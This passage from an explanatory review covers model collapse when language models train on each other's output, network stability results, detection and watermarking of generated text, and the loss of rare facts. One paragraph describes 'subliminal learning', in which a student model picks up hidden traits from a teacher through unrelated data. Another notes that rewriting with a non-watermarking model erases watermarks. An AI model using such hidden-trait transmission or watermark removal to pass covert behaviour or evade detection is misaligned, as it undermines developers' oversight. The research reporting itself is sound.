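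The linear regression analysis gives each model's average error and variance at every generation. At first, a model reflects only its own data and the public set. Later, it becomes a weighted combination of the estimates from all the developers' data, even though nobody has shared any private data. If some real data remain in use and the data together cover every input direction, all the models become correct on average, including those whose own data left some directions undetermined. With α = 1, the variance grows linearly, as in the replace regime.

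A small example shows why some real data must stay in the mixture. Model A has no data on a topic and starts with an error of 1, while model B has good data and starts at 0. Each round's generated data have the average error of the two models, and A learns the topic only from those data. If B gives half its weight to its real data, the errors after one round are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. Both then shrink by a quarter per round, to 0.04 and 0.02 after ten rounds. If B also trains only on generated data, A still improves, but B gets worse, and both errors stay at 0.5.

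The experiments followed this pattern. Vu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a language model, one on science questions and one on school mathematics, and used a collection of books as the public data. They ran 15 generations with 12,500 examples each. The table gives the starting and final loss for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 at β = 0.5.

| Model and test | No generated data | Half generated | All generated |
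|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 1.2 → 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 → 2.5 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 → 4.2 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 3.7 → 3.0 |

When half the data was generated, each model kept its own skill and gained much of the other's. Results were similar for a smaller model, a larger model, and three models at once. Part of the gain may come from real text, because the models generated their data by completing prompts from the private datasets, which exposed each model to real questions from the other's subject. On the web, people's questions to chatbots could have a similar effect, but only for topics that people ask about.

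The exchange also made the models more alike. Vu and colleagues converted the outputs into vectors and measured their similarity, where 1 means the same direction. For science prompts, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the data was generated, and fell slightly to 0.70 when none was. For the shared books, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.59 even without generated data, because both models kept training on the same public text.

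Wei and colleagues extend the question to networks, in which each model may use output from some models and not others. Their theory assumes unlimited samples, so it has no random walk. They analyze whether the models stabilize after a small disturbance. Each model has an amplification factor, which is high if it uses much synthetic data and its real data constrain its parameters only weakly. These factors and the pattern of which models train on which others' output together form a matrix, and the network is stable if that matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1.

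For the mean of a Gaussian with known variance, the amplification factor is the synthetic share of the training data, so the network is stable whenever every model uses some real data. More complex models can be unstable at a lower synthetic share. A single closed chain of models that amplifies a disturbance on average is enough to remove the guarantee of stability, even if all the other chains dampen it.

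Wei and colleagues also calculate how different models remain from one another when their real data differ. In the simplest case, every model draws on the same pool and reproduces its training mixture exactly. The differences between the models' average outputs then shrink by the synthetic share g. For example, if one model's real data have a mean height of 160 cm and another's a mean of 180 cm, the models' averages settle at 165 and 175 cm when half the training data is generated, and at 162.4 and 177.6 cm when 24% is. If the network consists of groups with few links between them, more of the difference between groups remains.

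Wei and colleagues retrained four image generators on CIFAR-10 photographs and on each other's output. More synthetic data led to worse images, and denser networks of generators usually made the generators more alike. Generators retrained in isolation stayed different, but Wei and colleagues attribute this to instability rather than useful variety. The results come from a single run of each network.

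Exchanging outputs with other models adds content to a model when their real data cover something its own data lack. When all the models have already learned a subject, exchange mainly averages their differences, including those that come from accurate but unusual data. Xie and Hu also describe subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait, such as a preference for owls, from data unrelated to that trait. This appeared in experiments only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A developer that trains a new model on the output of its predecessor may therefore pass on hidden traits that output from another company's model would not.

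### Separating human from generated text

Detection of generated text has improved quickly. In tests by Desai and colleagues on 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully generated texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of English texts written by people, which is about as good as the best specialised detector. If 24% of a corpus is fully generated, a filter with these error rates would reduce the share to 0.9%. Text that a person wrote and a model then edited is harder to detect, and the best models recognise only about four in five of these texts. If the 24% were all edited text, it would still make up 6% of the corpus after filtering. Edited text is probably less harmful than fully generated text, because its content comes from a person.

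These detectors are expensive to run on the whole web. Desai and colleagues report a cost of $27 per 1,000 documents for GPT-6.1 Sol, so checking the 1.6 billion usable pages of an average Common Crawl snapshot would cost about $43 million. The detector that Visokay and colleagues used is free and processed 30 pages per second. At that rate, one snapshot would take about 20 months, or less if many machines ran in parallel. But this detector is much less accurate. On English pages, filtering with it would reduce an AI-generated share of 33% only to about 12%.

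Watermarking, which Xie and Hu list among the proposed remedies, makes detection easier by marking text as the model writes it. A secret key slightly shifts the model's choices between suitable words, and a test with the same key reveals the pattern. This works only on text from developers who add the mark and share a way to test for it, and rewriting the text with a model that doesn't watermark its output can erase the mark. If 24% of pages were generated and half of those carried a perfectly reliable mark, removing the marked pages would reduce the generated share to 14%.

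The date of a crawl is a simpler label. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, and its early snapshots can't contain text from later models. When Visokay and colleagues ran a leading detector on 20,100 pages from before 2022, it flagged two as AI-generated. A developer can therefore give old pages more weight as real data without examining them, but those pages contain nothing about later events.

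### Average loss and rare content

Contamination looks manageable when measured by average loss. Human text still makes up most of the web, developers keep old data, and people still write about half of new English articles. An accumulating Gaussian loop converges to the true distribution if a constant share of its data is real, however small that share is, even without labels separating real data from synthetic. Sampling error is small at current data sizes, and many models contribute to the training data.

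Rare content is more vulnerable because its survival depends on the number of documents that contain it. If a training corpus of fixed size contains three copies of a fact on average, the chance that it contains none is 5%. If generated pages without the fact take up 24% of the corpus, the expected number of copies falls to 2.3 and the chance of losing the fact doubles to 10%. If they take up half, the chance is 22%. A larger corpus can make up for this if it includes more human documents.

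Generated text is also most common on the sites likely to hold a lot of rare content. It appears on 27% of pages in the least-linked domains, which belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. This share overstates the loss of rare content, because an AI-edited page about a village club can still give the right opening hours. None of these studies measured how many facts such pages have lost.

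Filters can do more damage to rare content than a round of resampling. The filters for Olmo 3 removed 78.5% of pages. If they had removed pages at random, a fact on three pages would have had a 48% chance of disappearing. The filters mostly target low-quality pages, so the true figure for useful facts is probably lower. Unlike in the loop, the raw pages stay in the archive, where a later developer can recover them.

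Removing suspected AI text can also remove human writing. The free detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of pages from before 2022 that combine English with another language. Its mistakes cluster by website, apparently because page templates trigger them, so a filter could remove every page of a small bilingual site. The training data would then lose any fact that appears only on that site, even though no model had altered it.
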